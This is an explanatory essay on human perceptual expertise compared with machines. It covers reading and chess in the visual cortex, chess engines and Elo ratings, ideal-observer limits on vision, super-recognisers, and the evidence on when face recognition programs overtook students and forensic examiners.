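Recognising chunks presumably takes up part of the visual system, which evolved for other purposes. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed a general theory of how this happens, neuronal recycling, in which each learner's brain has to find a "neuronal niche" for an invention such as writing. *A cultural side effect* quotes their definition of a niche as existing systems "sufficiently close to the required function" and flexible enough to devote some of their resources to the new use. If they are right, a new skill should settle in a predictable part of the brain, and older functions may lose space there.

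Reading is the best-supported case of a learned skill using brain areas that already served other purposes. The brain's word area is in the same place in readers of different languages and scripts. Face processing seems to shift to make room for it. According to *From Action to Cognition*, illiterate adults respond to faces about equally in both hemispheres, whereas readers respond more strongly in the right. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times, before and during their first year of school, to track how the word area develops. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* notes that it formed in places that had previously responded to pictures of tools. A separate study of schoolchildren found word areas growing where the brain had responded to limbs.

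Literate and illiterate adults also differ in many other ways, however, as do children before and after a year of school. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial. They assigned five-year-olds to 30 hours of lessons over two weeks, either in letters or in spoken language, and measured the children's brain responses before and after. The two kinds of lesson changed the future word area in different ways, but responses to faces did not shrink as responses to words grew. Among children who learned letters, those whose response to words grew most also tended to show a bigger increase for faces. Two weeks wasn't long enough to produce a preference for words, so words could still compete with faces later. There is currently good evidence that reading reuses a suitable part of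 the visual system, and mixed evidence that this impairs face recognition.

### Chess in the face area

Merim Bilalić and colleagues reported in 2011 that the fusiform face area responded more to chess positions in experts than in novices, even when the task was only to count the pieces. Chess positions are useful for this test because, unlike greebles, they don't look like faces. *Fusiform Face Area in Chess Expertise* (Bilalić, 2013) reports scans of 12 experts and 14 novices as they looked at faces, whole positions and single pieces. Faces produced the strongest response in both groups. The experts' face area responded more than the novices' to whole positions, but not to single pieces. A further experiment, with eight people in each group, used only a king and one other piece. It found no difference between the groups' responses, even when players had to judge whether the king was in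 check.

This does not fit well with the usual form of the expertise hypothesis, which holds that the area distinguishes between similar members of a category, since players do this when they identify a knight or a bishop. Bilalić suggests that the area processes a complicated arrangement of parts as a unit, which would explain why it responds to faces and chess positions but shows no effect of expertise for a single rook. *Revisiting the Role of the Fusiform Face Area in Expertise* (Bilalić, 2016) reports the same pattern with a more sensitive method of analysis.

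Krawczyk, Boggan and colleagues did not find this effect when they scanned six experts and six novices for *The Neural Organization of Perception in Chess Experts*. Neither group's face areas responded more strongly to chess positions than to other images, and the experts' extra activity was in separate areas. Six experts could easily be too few to reveal a modest effect, but Bilalić's 2013 difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039), so it could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the face area plays only a small part in chess skill. *Beyond perceptual expertise* lists expert-related activity in many other regions, including some that control movement.

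A third line of evidence is behavioural. Bilalić cites a study in which people with more chess expertise did worse on a test of face perception, and suggests that the two skills may compete for the same brain areas. If that result holds up, it would be stronger evidence of overlap than the scans, though it would do little to identify which area the skills share.

Chess relies heavily on evolved perception, which matters more here than exactly where in the brain that perception happens. Scott Alexander compares the brain playing chess to a calculator built out of Minecraft blocks. The analogy describes calculation quite well but is a bad description of a master's perception. A master who sees a castled king and its defenders as one thing is using fast visual processing more or less as it normally works, after years of training on unusual objects.

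### How machines passed people

Chess programs combine search with evaluation. They search by listing the possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, and they evaluate by scoring the position at the end of each sequence. They then work backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can choose between positions worth +3 and −1 to White, and after the second, between 0 and +1. Black will choose −1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so White should play the second move, even though only the first could lead to +3.

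The number of possible sequences of moves grows very quickly. With about 35 legal moves per turn, two moves by each side produce 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences. Programs can skip many of these, because once one reply refutes a move, they don't need to examine the other replies. But they still need either great speed or good judgement about where to look.

Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions per second, using 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess. People had written and tuned the function it used to evaluate positions, which scored things like material and king safety. In 1997 it won two games against Kasparov, lost one and drew three.

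DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, began with only the rules. Its neural network took a position, estimated who would win, and listed moves worth examining. The program played millions of games against itself, using the network to guide its search. Training then adjusted the network to predict the results of those games and the moves the search had favored. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six, although it examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second. Like de Groot's masters, it got much of its strength from examining the right moves.

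Stockfish then adopted a neural network too, and since 2020 it has used a small one to evaluate positions while keeping its very fast search. A large network would slow the search too much. Stockfish's network is quick partly because a move changes only a few pieces, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. The network was trained on huge numbers of positions that programs had already scored, so this part of Stockfish's evaluation no longer comes from rules people wrote.

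### Reading the ratings

Chess ratings use a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Players gain points when they do better than their rating predicted and lose points when they do worse. If D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, the player's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

For a player rated 800 points below the opponent, 10^(800/400) is 100, so E is 1/101, or about one point in a hundred games. That point could come from one win or two draws, because the formula predicts a score rather than a chance of winning. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) works out this distinction in detail. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) includes a game in which a player rated 1551 beat one rated 2573, although the formula gives the weaker player about one point in 360 games.

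The best human ratings have changed little in the past decade or so. Magnus Carlsen was rated 2853 in September 2015 (*Giraffe*, 2015) and 2872 in January 2020 (*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, 2020). Chess engines are rated much higher. The programs in fifth to tenth place on *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* have ratings between 3641 and 3722. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4103, but for Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

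The human and engine rating lists aren't on the same scale, so subtracting the human record of 2882 from an engine's rating doesn't show how much stronger the engine is. The rating formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine would leave all predictions about games between engines unchanged. Only games between engines and rated humans could determine the gap between the lists, and *Giraffe* notes that there are too few. Engine ratings also depend on hardware and thinking time, which is why Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, describes time limits that testers adjust to a particular processor.

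Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* uses ratings of 3100 for the best program and 2900 for the best person to conclude that the program would win about 76% of the time. It wrongly treats the separate rating lists for programs and people as one, and it mistakes an expected score for a chance of winning. Engines are certainly far ahead, but nobody knows by exactly how many points.

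### How far is anyone from perfect play?

To judge how good humans are at chess in absolute terms, we would need to know the rating of a player who never made a mistake, not just how far machines are ahead. One attempt to estimate that rating used the program Rybka 3 to measure how much value players' moves lost on average. In units of roughly a pawn, the loss per move was about 0.057 for players rated 2700 and 0.088 for players rated 2200. Extending a straight line to zero loss gives perfect play a rating of 3571.

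This figure is somewhat plausible. Suppose a player rated 2800 could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and lost the rest. The player would score 1% of the possible points, which corresponds to a gap of about 800 rating points, so perfect play would be rated about 3600. But nobody knows whether the player could manage that many draws. Rybka 3 is also much weaker than today's programs, so some of the moves it evaluated as good may have been mistakes.

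Another way to estimate the rating of perfect play uses the fact that stronger players draw more often. If the draw rate rises in a straight line with rating, every game ends in a draw at about 5,240. The choice of method makes a large difference. The human record holder would score about two points in 100 games against a perfect player rated 3,571, but about one point in 770,000 games against one rated 5,240.

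Correspondence chess offers a hint that strong engines are close to some kind of ceiling. Many events allow players to consult engines, and *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that games at the highest level end in draws so often that Elo ratings can barely separate the best players. This would make sense if chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe. But the ceiling is then less well defined. A player who picked any move that didn't lose would be perfect in one sense but might still draw with fairly weak opponents, while another perfect player could set traps for them and get a much higher rating.

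### Are people just bad at chess?

The software developer Steve Newman, who writes Am I Stronger Yet?, tests this idea by comparing chess with arithmetic. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million very simple operations. A person would need weeks and would almost certainly make mistakes, while the processor in a cheap smartphone can do more of these multiplications in one second than a person could in a lifetime. The machine's advantage in chess is far smaller, and IBM needed 480 special chips to beat Kasparov narrowly. Newman thinks this is because chess depends partly on complex patterns, which human brains handle reasonably well, and partly on exploring thousands of separate lines of play, which they don't.

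The comparison isn't entirely fair, because it measures multiplication by speed and chess by results. A program can multiply a trillion times faster than a person, but it can't score more than one point per game. The 1997 match does allow a rough comparison of speed at chess. Kasparov can't have examined more than a few positions per second, against about 200 million for Deep Blue, yet the match was close. His knowledge of which moves to examine must have made up for Deep Blue being many millions of times faster. No human skill makes up for slowness at multiplication in that way. Chess programs have since gained much better judgement too, so a laptop can now do what required a supercomputer in 1997.

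So the claim that people are hopeless at chess seems wrong about the best players, but it is closer to the truth about everyone else, including Newman, who says he is bad at it. *Giraffe* gives a rating of about 1000 for a beginner who knows the rules and a threshold of 2500 for the grandmaster title, which fewer than 1% of rated tournament players reach. By the Elo formula, the beginner would score about one point in 5,600 games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

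## How close do human perceivers come to the best possible performance?

Nobody knows how strong a perfect chess player would be, but for some visual tasks researchers can calculate the best result anyone could get from the information in an image, and then measure how far people fall short of it. This directly tests the premise that selection made people so good at recognizing faces that only a machine with exceptional abilities could beat them.

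### Calculating a perfect score

An ideal observer is a calculation of the best performance that the information in a stimulus allows. Suppose the task is to say which of ten pictures lies behind random visual noise, like the snow on an untuned television. The ideal observer has an exact copy of each picture, called a template. For each template, it multiplies every point of the noisy image by the matching point of the template and adds up the products. It then picks the template with the highest total.

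With images of only three points, where 1 is bright and −1 is dark, two templates might be (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). If the noisy image is (0.4, −0.9, −0.2), the first template's total is 0.4 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.1 and the second's is −0.4 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −1.5, so the ideal observer picks the first. Noise will sometimes give the wrong template the highest total, so even the ideal observer makes mistakes, though no other method makes fewer.

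Researchers often express performance as sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how far apart the evidence for two possible answers lies on average, in units of the evidence's random variation. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Efficiency, as defined in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, compares human sensitivity with the ideal observer's:

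efficiency = (human d′ / ideal d′)²

If a person has a d′ of 1.5 and the ideal observer has a d′ of 6, the person's efficiency is (1.5/6)² = 0.0625, or about 6%. Even at that efficiency, in a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer and under the usual statistical assumptions, the person would be right about 77% of the time, compared with about 99.9% for the ideal observer.

The ratio is squared because d′ grows in proportion to the square root of the number of independent pieces of evidence combined. An observer who made perfect use of one sixteenth of the evidence would have a quarter of the ideal observer's sensitivity. So a person with an efficiency of 6% does as well as an ideal observer given 6% of the evidence.

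### Near the limits of physics

Human vision comes close to a physical limit at some tasks. In the 1940s, Hecht and colleagues found that people whose eyes had adapted to the dark could report flashes of only about five to seven photons. *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people can see just one. The light source produced photons in pairs, and when a camera detected one of a pair, the researchers knew the other had gone towards the viewer's eye. In each trial, one of three young men sat in a dark chamber, heard two sounds, and said which one had come with a light. In 2,420 trials with a single photon, they were right 51.6% of the time.

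This is better than it looks, because only about 6% of the photons would have produced a signal in the retina, by Tinsley and colleagues' estimate. A viewer who noticed every such signal and guessed on all other trials would have been right 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 53% of the time. But the viewers' actual result could be luck, since it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0545). The evidence was stronger in the trials where viewers felt most confident, in which they were right 60% of the time.

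In *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024) doubt that people can see single photons. They cite their own unpublished near-repeat of the experiment, in which viewers did no better than chance. They also tested how well five people could detect a dim flash and how well they could tell which of two dim flashes was brighter. The number of photons in a flash varies at random, which limits how well any observer can do either task. The five people came close to that limit when comparing two flashes, but were far from it when detecting one.

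This seems to be because a circuit in the retina passes on a signal only if two or more photons arrive close together. The circuit removes much of the noise, which helps people compare flashes, but it also removes most signals from single photons. Kilpeläinen and colleagues conclude that evolution probably did not optimise vision for seeing single photons. If so, selection can bring people close to the best possible performance at one task but leave them well short of it at a very similar one.

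### Faces in noise

People fall far short of the best possible performance at identifying faces, at least in the laboratory. Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999), in *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers*, photographed ten people whom all their observers knew well. They hid each person's hair under a cap, cropped the pictures to an oval, and adjusted them to have the same overall mix of coarse and fine detail. A face appeared for less than half a second in flickering noise, and the observer picked it out from ten small pictures. Gold and colleagues measured how much contrast the human observers and the ideal observer each needed to be right two thirds of the time.

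Gold and colleagues found that human efficiency was about 0.5 to 1.5%. They calculated efficiency from the energy in the image, which is proportional to the square of the contrast, so a person with 1% efficiency needs ten times as much contrast as the ideal observer. Unfamiliarity can't explain this low efficiency, because the participants knew the people in the pictures.

The same experiment included letters of the alphabet, and observers were about as efficient with letters as with faces. When the noise stayed still instead of flickering, efficiency rose to as much as 8% for letters but did not rise for faces. So the evolved skill was no closer to the best possible performance than the culturally learned one, and in one condition it was further away. The experiment had only a few observers, and letters are much simpler shapes than faces, but the result is the opposite of what one would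 expect if selection had made people nearly unbeatable at recognizing faces.

People have scored much higher on some other tasks. Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995), in *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low pass filtered objects*, list efficiencies of 2.7 to 7.8% for recognising simple three-dimensional objects, 25% for judging symmetry, and 60% for estimating the average of a scatter plot, a skill that did not evolve. However, comparing results between laboratories is risky. The same list gives 42% for letters, far above Gold and colleagues' figure, and at least part of that gap comes from differences in the kind of noise used.

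Gold and colleagues also filtered the pictures so that each contained detail at only one scale, from very coarse to very fine. The ideal observer could identify the faces at every scale. With the narrowest filters, people could identify them at only one or two of the seven scales, although they could read letters at all but the finest. The filtered pictures therefore contained information about identity that people could not use. A machine that can use this information may outperform people even if it uses the rest no better than they do.

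These results don't show that evolution did a poor job. The ideal observer in the experiment has exact copies of the only ten pictures that can appear, each in the right size and position. Outside the laboratory, a friend's face looks different whenever the head turns or the light changes, so template matching, which compares an image point by point with a stored picture, would soon fail. To cope with such changes, human vision has to ignore some of the detail that template matching uses, which is a disadvantage only when nothing changes.

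One follow-up measurement by Gold and colleagues supports this explanation. When they limited the noise to the same scale of detail as the filtered face, the task became no easier for the ideal observer, but the efficiency of the one person they tested rose to between about 1.6 and 2.5 times its previous value. He had apparently been using information from scales at which the picture contained only noise. Using every scale is sensible with real faces, because they have detail at all of them.

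Pachai, Sekuler and Bennett (2013), in *Sensitivity to Information Conveyed by Horizontal Contours is Correlated with Face Identification*, made the task a little more natural by showing each of ten faces from many angles, so the ideal observer also had to allow for changes of view. Human efficiency was still low, partly because people relied less than they should have on horizontal detail, such as the lines of the eyes and eyebrows, which carries more information about identity than vertical detail. Among the 32 observers, those who relied more on horizontal detail tended to identify upright faces at lower contrast (the correlation was −0.52).

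This kind of inefficiency is harder to excuse, because real faces have eyebrows too. *Facial feature representations in visual working memory* explains that viewers should give most weight to features that have high contrast and vary a lot between people. But giving the most useful features too much weight would also be a mistake, so a rule such as "look at the eyebrows" would not be ideal.

Nobody can calculate an ideal observer for everyday face recognition, because that would require a full description of how faces vary with age, mood, lighting and camera. People may be much closer to the limit in daily life than in these experiments. But the experiments show that a face image can contain far more information than people extract from it, so machines had plenty of room to do better.

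### Which task did selection favour?

Natural selection can improve one skill without improving a similar one. The face skill it most likely improved is recognising familiar people, which was useful long before there were photographs to match. People had usually seen the faces of those they knew many times, in motion and from all sides. Remembering a stranger after one meeting must sometimes have been useful too, so selection may also have had some effect on that skill.

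People are very good at recognising those they know. Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton estimated in 2018 that a typical person knows about 5,000 faces. Their volunteers listed as many people as they could from their own lives, and then as many famous people as they could. They then looked through photographs of several thousand celebrities, which showed how many more faces they could recognise than recall. Individual estimates ranged from about 1,000 to 10,000. The total is rough because the researchers assumed that people forget to list acquaintances about as often as they forget to list celebrities.

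Familiarity also greatly improves performance on the photo-sorting test, in which people who don't know the two women pictured typically sort 40 photographs of them into nine piles. In their 2011 experiment, Jenkins and colleagues used photographs of two Dutch celebrities whom their British volunteers did not know. Dutch volunteers who did know them sorted the photographs almost perfectly. The British volunteers often split one woman's photographs into several piles but rarely put both women in the same pile. This fits Young and Burton's explanation that viewers mistake changes in a stranger's appearance for changes of identity.

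Young and Burton conclude that expertise with familiar faces consists of thousands of separate skills, one for each face a person knows, rather than a general skill with faces. If it were a general skill, a lifetime of looking at faces should have made everyone good with strangers' faces too. Yet the average person gets about 10 to 30% of the answers wrong on standard tests with strangers' faces. Most training helps little, and a job that involves comparing faces every day doesn't reliably help either.

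Bruno Rossion replied in 2018 that humans are experts with unfamiliar faces too. The inversion effect is good evidence for his view, because it also occurs with strangers' faces. In the experiment by Pachai and colleagues, efficiency was roughly four to ten times higher for upright faces than for upside-down ones, depending on the noise, although both contain the same information. The observers presumably did not know the ten people in the photographs. If so, they must have used a general skill with upright faces.

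Another possible reply to Young and Burton is that the tests are difficult. In *Information sampling differences supporting superior face identity processing ability* (Dunn, Miellet and White, 2024), software searched the passport photographs of 20,000 people to find the one who looked most like each target, and photographs of the same person were taken about ten years apart. Two strangers chosen at random would be much easier to tell apart. But this reply works less well for older tests, in which people make many mistakes even with photographs taken on the same day.

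Much of the disagreement is about what to compare people with. Ordinary people are experts at recognising strangers' faces compared with someone who is face-blind, or with their own performance on upside-down faces, but not compared with how well they recognise their friends. In contests with machines, the standard is the highest score the photographs allow. Nothing in Rossion's reply suggests that people are close to that limit.

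People do even worse with strangers from ethnic groups that they seldom see. Meissner and Brigham, who reviewed about 30 years of research in 2001, found that people were 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it came from their own group, and 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it came from another group. Experience seems to be the main cause. In 2005, Sangrigoli and colleagues tested adults who were born in Korea and adopted as children by European families. Like other people who had grown up in Europe, they were better with European faces. This resembles Sugita's finding that monkeys became good at telling apart only the kind of face they had seen. The human standard for recognising strangers therefore depends partly on whose faces are in the test.

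### From face blindness to super-recognisers

Average scores also hide very large differences between people, who range from those with lifelong face blindness to super-recognisers, whose exceptional ability to recognise faces is mostly untrained. Stantić, Pounder and colleagues (2025), in *Individuals who are 'super recognisers' show superior performance on independent measures*, gave three standard tests to 32 super-recognisers and 32 typical viewers. Guessing would give 50% on the two matching tests and 33% on the memory test.

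| Test | What people do | Typical viewers | Super-recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow Face Matching Test | Judge whether two photographs show the same person (40 pairs) | 83% correct | 96% correct |
| Oxford Face Matching Test | The same, with 200 pairs shown for 1.6 seconds each | 75% correct | 82% correct |
| Cambridge Face Memory Test | Learn six faces, then pick them out from groups of three | 78% correct | 98% correct |

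The Glasgow result shows that the photographs contained enough information to get nearly every answer right. Typical viewers got one pair in six wrong mostly because they failed to use that information. This argument is simpler than the one from ideal observers, and it applies to ordinary photographs without added noise.

But the table exaggerates the difference in memory between the groups. The super-recognisers had qualified for the study partly through a longer version of the same memory test, and their scores come from that earlier session. Stantić and colleagues also replaced six typical viewers whose memory scores were unusually low or high. The Oxford test is a fairer comparison, and on it three of the 32 super-recognisers scored no better than the average typical viewer.

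Stantić and colleagues tested whether super-recognisers are better at perceiving faces, remembering them, or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. To measure perception separately, they had viewers rate how similar pairs of faces looked, and counted ratings closer to the average of three face recognition programs as better. Super-recognisers as a group did better at perception, memory and matching. Earlier work with the same method had found that face-blind people do worse at all three, which suggests that the two groups may be opposite ends of one range. But the measure of perception assumes that the programs' similarity scores are correct, and four of the super-recognisers gave ratings considerably further from those scores than the average typical viewer did.

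Researchers have not agreed on how good someone has to be to count as a super-recogniser. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, criticise an earlier study by Phillips and colleagues for accepting anyone who had scored above average on any test in the field. A large part of the population would qualify by that standard. Other researchers require exceptional scores on several tests. Studies in which a machine beats "super-recognisers" may therefore have tested people of very different ability.

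Ramon and Vowels tested whether laboratory scores predict success with real police material. They invited the whole Berlin police force, about 18,000 people, and analysed the 270 officers who completed every test. Of these, 68 met a strict laboratory definition of a super-recogniser. The share was this high presumably because people who are good with faces were more likely to volunteer and finish. As a group, the 68 did better on all five police tests, by margins ranging from modest to very large. But the laboratory tests were not very good at identifying which officers would do best.

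### What the best perceivers look at

Super-recognisers move their eyes differently from other people. In their passport-photo study, Dunn and colleagues tracked the eyes of 40 super-recognisers, three forensic face examiners and 35 students. In half of the trials, a "spotlight" showed viewers only the area they were looking at, about a quarter of the face at a time. The spotlight reduced every group's accuracy by a similar amount, which suggests that super-recognisers do not depend on taking in the whole face at once. With the spotlight, the students scored barely above chance. Most super-recognisers still did well, but seven fell to chance.

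The students looked mostly at the eyes, while the super-recognisers and examiners spread their gaze more widely over the face. The super-recognisers' first three glances were much like the students', and the difference appeared only afterwards. The examiners paid less attention to the eyes from the start, probably because of their training, though three people are too few to be sure. Both of the more accurate groups also took longer to decide, so some of their advantage could have come from looking for longer.

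In a second study that controlled viewing time, *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition*, Dunn, Varela and colleagues (2025) used eye-tracking records of 37 super-recognisers and 68 typical viewers who had studied each new face for five seconds. They used these records to reconstruct what had reached each viewer's retina, sharp where the person had looked and blurred elsewhere. They gave the reconstructed images to nine deep neural networks trained on face recognition and measured how well each network could match them to ordinary photographs.

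The networks did better with the parts of the face that typical viewers had looked at than with randomly chosen parts, and slightly better again with the parts that super-recognisers had looked at. Super-recognisers had seen more of each face, but a small advantage remained after the researchers accounted for this, so the super-recognisers had probably also chosen more useful parts. The evidence for the difference between the two groups before this adjustment is not strong, since it was only just significant on a one-tailed test.

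This study used the networks as an imperfect substitute for the ideal observer, which nobody can calculate for ordinary photographs. If a network can identify someone from an image, the image must contain enough information to do so, but a network that fails may have missed information that was there. With that caution, the small effect suggests that good eye movements explain only part of super-recognisers' accuracy. Much of their advantage probably comes from how their brains process the image afterwards.

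## At which face tasks have machines overtaken people?

The best programs now beat most people at deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger. They passed students first, in 2007, and reached professional examiners about ten years later. The evidence on bad footage and identical twins is more mixed, and the tests have mostly left out the faces of friends and relatives, which people know best.

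### How a program compares two faces

A face recognition program computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each photograph and compares two embeddings to get a similarity score. Before computing an embedding, it finds the face and lines it up in a standard position, as Patrick Grother of NIST explained in a June 2026 talk, *Face recognition*.

Many systems compare embeddings the way the ideal observer compares images, by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The embedding (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against (0.8, 0.6), which probably comes from the same person, and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 against (0.8, −0.6), which probably comes from someone else. This works better than comparing raw images because a good network produces numbers that change little when the head turns and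 a lot when the person is different.

The network acquires this property in training. Google's FaceNet learned from three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. Let d₁ be the squared distance between the two embeddings of the same person, and d₂ the squared distance from the first of them to the other person's embedding. The penalty that training tries to reduce is:

penalty = d₁ − d₂ + 0.2, or zero if that is negative

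Suppose d₁ is 0.9 and d₂ is 1.0. The other person's photograph is only slightly further away, so the penalty is 0.1. Training adjusts the network's settings slightly to lower the penalty, which moves the two photographs of one person closer together and the third further away. After very many of these changes, the network can also tell apart people who were not in its training set. ArcFace, a later method, moves each photograph towards a reference point for its person rather than another photograph, with much the same result.

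Glint360K, a large public training set, contains about 17 million photographs of 360,000 people. That is roughly 70 times as many people as the 5,000 whose faces a typical person knows, but the set has only about 47 photographs of each. People get many more views of the faces they know. Their eyes move to a new point about three times a second, so an hour's conversation could provide up to 10,000 slightly different views of one face. People also pass thousands of strangers in the street, but nobody tells them which glimpses were of the same person. Because a network trains on far more faces than a person knows, but with far fewer views of each, the two are likely to be good at different things.

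To search a database, a program compares the embedding of one face with every embedding in the database. At an airport gate, it might report only matches that score above the threshold. In police investigations, it often returns the most similar faces whatever their scores, so it produces a list of candidates even if the right person isn't in the database. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes a theft investigation in Detroit in which police searched about 49 million photographs using a poor still from a surveillance camera. Two programs returned 243 candidates each. An old driving licence photograph of a man named Williams was ninth on one list, but his current one was on neither. An analyst picked Williams from the list, and police arrested him for a theft he hadn't committed.

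### From students to examiners

In *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans* (2007), O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues reported an early case of programs outperforming people. They gave 49 students and seven programs 240 pairs of photographs and had them judge whether each pair showed the same person. One photograph in each pair had passport-style lighting, and the other was taken in a less controlled setting, such as a corridor. Everyone pictured was white, and no pair showed a man and a woman, so neither race nor sex gave the answer away. An older program had sorted the pairs into easy and difficult ones. Six of the seven programs did better than the students on the easy pairs, and three did better on the difficult ones.

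The two-second limit on viewing each pair doesn't explain the students' result, because another group with unlimited time did no better. The programs were also far from good enough for most security work. When set to accept one in 1,000 different-person pairs, the median program recognised only 42% of same-person pairs across the change of lighting. In a test with controlled lighting in both photographs, the median was 91%. These programs came before the deep neural networks that dominate the field today.

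Machines took longer to overtake people on harder photographs. AFCEA's *The Accuracy of Machines in Facial Recognition* reports a talk by O'Toole on experiments that began in 2010 and used pairs of photographs with differences in lighting, clothing, hairstyle and expression. Machines were much more accurate than people on easy and moderately difficult pairs, but only about as accurate on the hardest.

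The best-known claims that machines had overtaken people came in 2014 and 2015, from tests on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs, mostly of public figures. Facebook researchers reported in 2014 that their network DeepFace could tell whether two photographs showed the same person in 97.35% of pairs, just short of a human score of 97.53%. Chaochao Lu and Xiaoou Tang then reported 98.52% with another program and said it had surpassed human performance. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* calls Lu and Tang's paper the first to show machines ahead, but this overlooks the 2007 result.

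The human score in this comparison was a poor measure of what one person can do. Neeraj Kumar and colleagues obtained it by averaging several people's answers to each pair, which cancels out many individual mistakes. Because of this averaging, Merino and colleagues left the study out of their review of human accuracy. Viewers would also have recognised some of the celebrities, so the test mixed familiar faces with unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues did crop the photographs tightly to the face for this score. With the whole photograph visible, people judged 99.20% of the pairs correctly, which is better than either program. With only the face covered, they still judged about 94% correctly.

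Averaging and fame both raised the human score, so one ordinary person looking only at strangers' faces would probably have done worse. But flaws in the photographs could also help a program. Dooley and colleagues inspected this collection and a second one, CelebA, and found wrong names, the same picture saved twice with different cropping, and people photographed twice at one event in the same clothes. A program can match two copies of a picture even if it is bad at recognizing faces. The 2014 and 2015 claims are therefore very weak evidence of how well people or programs recognize faces, even though their conclusion was probably right.

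Dooley and colleagues then made a cleaner test from the two collections. They checked the labels by hand, removed questions that could be answered from clothing or background, and matched the people in each question by sex and skin type. In their 2021 study, 545 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person and which of nine faces matched a given one. Computers were more accurate at both tasks, and the commercial systems were "phenomenally accurate". The pictures were still of celebrities, which can only have helped the human participants.

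None of these studies included people who compare faces for a living. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested several such groups and four networks on the same 20 pairs, which were chosen to be very hard. The reviewers in the table below are trained staff who make faster and less rigorous comparisons than examiners.

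| Group or network | Number of people | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Best network of 2017 | – | 0.96 |
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Face reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Other network of 2017 | – | 0.85 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Network of 2016 | – | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Network of 2015 | – | 0.68 |

In about two years, networks went from the level of students to that of examiners. Everyone tested except the students had a generous three months to finish the test. Still, 35% of the examiners and 23% of the super-recognisers did better than the best network, and every group except the students had at least one person with a perfect score.

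The gap between the best network and the median examiner is also very small. According to Merino and colleagues, 12 of the 20 pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people, which gives 12 × 8 = 96 comparisons for the AUC. A difference of 0.03 is about three of those comparisons, and a single difficult pair could account for it. The best network's lead over the students is about 27 comparisons, which is much harder to explain by chance. So in 2018 there was strong evidence that programs had passed ordinary people, and the results suggested that they were about level with examiners. It is harder to compare the programs with super-recognisers, because there were only 13 and they had qualified through a single standard test or through their work. A more strictly chosen group might have scored higher.

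### Where the programs stand now

NIST has kept testing programs since then, and they have improved a great deal. Its tests don't include people, so they measure the programs' progress since the last comparisons with humans but provide no new human score.

Grother's talk includes two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One 2014 program gave the pair a similarity score so low that 48% of comparisons between different people would have scored at least as high. Programs from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair scores so high that fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would reach them.

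He also put his own 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people and searched it with later photographs of himself. Programs from about 2023 ranked the portrait first even when he wore sunglasses or had turned his head by 60 degrees. In 2026, programs also ranked it first when given a photograph in full profile. A few pictures remained too hard, and for one of them the portrait didn't appear among the first 50 candidates. These pictures all show one man, so they illustrate what the programs can do but don't measure how often they succeed.

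NIST measures the error rates of face recognition programs in large tests. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported on a test of more than 350 programs. Some of the programs compared border photographs, which are only of medium quality, with imperfect poses and exposure. The program ranked 112th on this task failed to match about 1.1% of same-person pairs, at a threshold that wrongly matched one in a million different-person pairs.

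Searches need even lower error rates. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people who were in the database and wrongly named someone in one out of 1,000 searches for people who weren't. At that rate, searching a database of 12 million would produce roughly one false match in 12 billion comparisons. The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says its program achieved top performance in the latest round of NIST's search test. NIST ran the test, but this description of the result is the company's own.

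Nobody could measure a person's error rate at this level, because judging a million pairs at five seconds each would take 58 days without sleep. But people make so many mistakes on short tests that there is little doubt machines would do better.

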